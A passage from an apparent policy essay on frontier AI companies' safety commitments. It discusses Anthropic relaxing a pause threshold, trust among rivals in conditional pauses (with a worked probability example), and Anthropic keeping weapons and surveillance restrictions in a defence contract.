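Schelling's theory partly supports Anthropic's argument, because a company that will pause whatever its rivals do gives them no reason to pause as well. In Payne's simulated crises, GPT-5.2's rivals took advantage of this kind of restraint. Guterres similarly said in September that isolated and unverifiable voluntary pauses would not solve the problem, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

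But Anthropic's decision to remove the threshold also affects what people expect of every other threshold. Suppose, as an invented example, that a company will pause only if all four of its main rivals do. If it thinks each rival has an independent 90 per cent chance of keeping its word, the chance that all four pause is about 66 per cent. If Anthropic's decision lowers its confidence in each rival to 70 per cent, that chance falls to about 24 per cent. A loss of trust therefore does more damage when a limit depends on several parties.

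A company that relaxes a threshold long before reaching it may simply have learned more about the risks. If it does so as its models approach the threshold, competitors will suspect that it will also drop its other promises when they become hard to keep. Revising a threshold openly is still better than breaching it secretly, because everybody can see what the company no longer promises.

Anthropic did hold to another limit at about the same time. According to the Call's organisers, in early 2026 it had a $200 million contract with the US Department of War and refused to drop its restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. More than a thousand Google and OpenAI employees then signed an open letter urging their own companies to uphold the same limits. Anthropic risked losing a customer by refusing, whereas it could have lost its place among the leading developers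 by pausing. The restrictions were also easy to describe, so people at rival companies could recognise them and ask their employers for the same.
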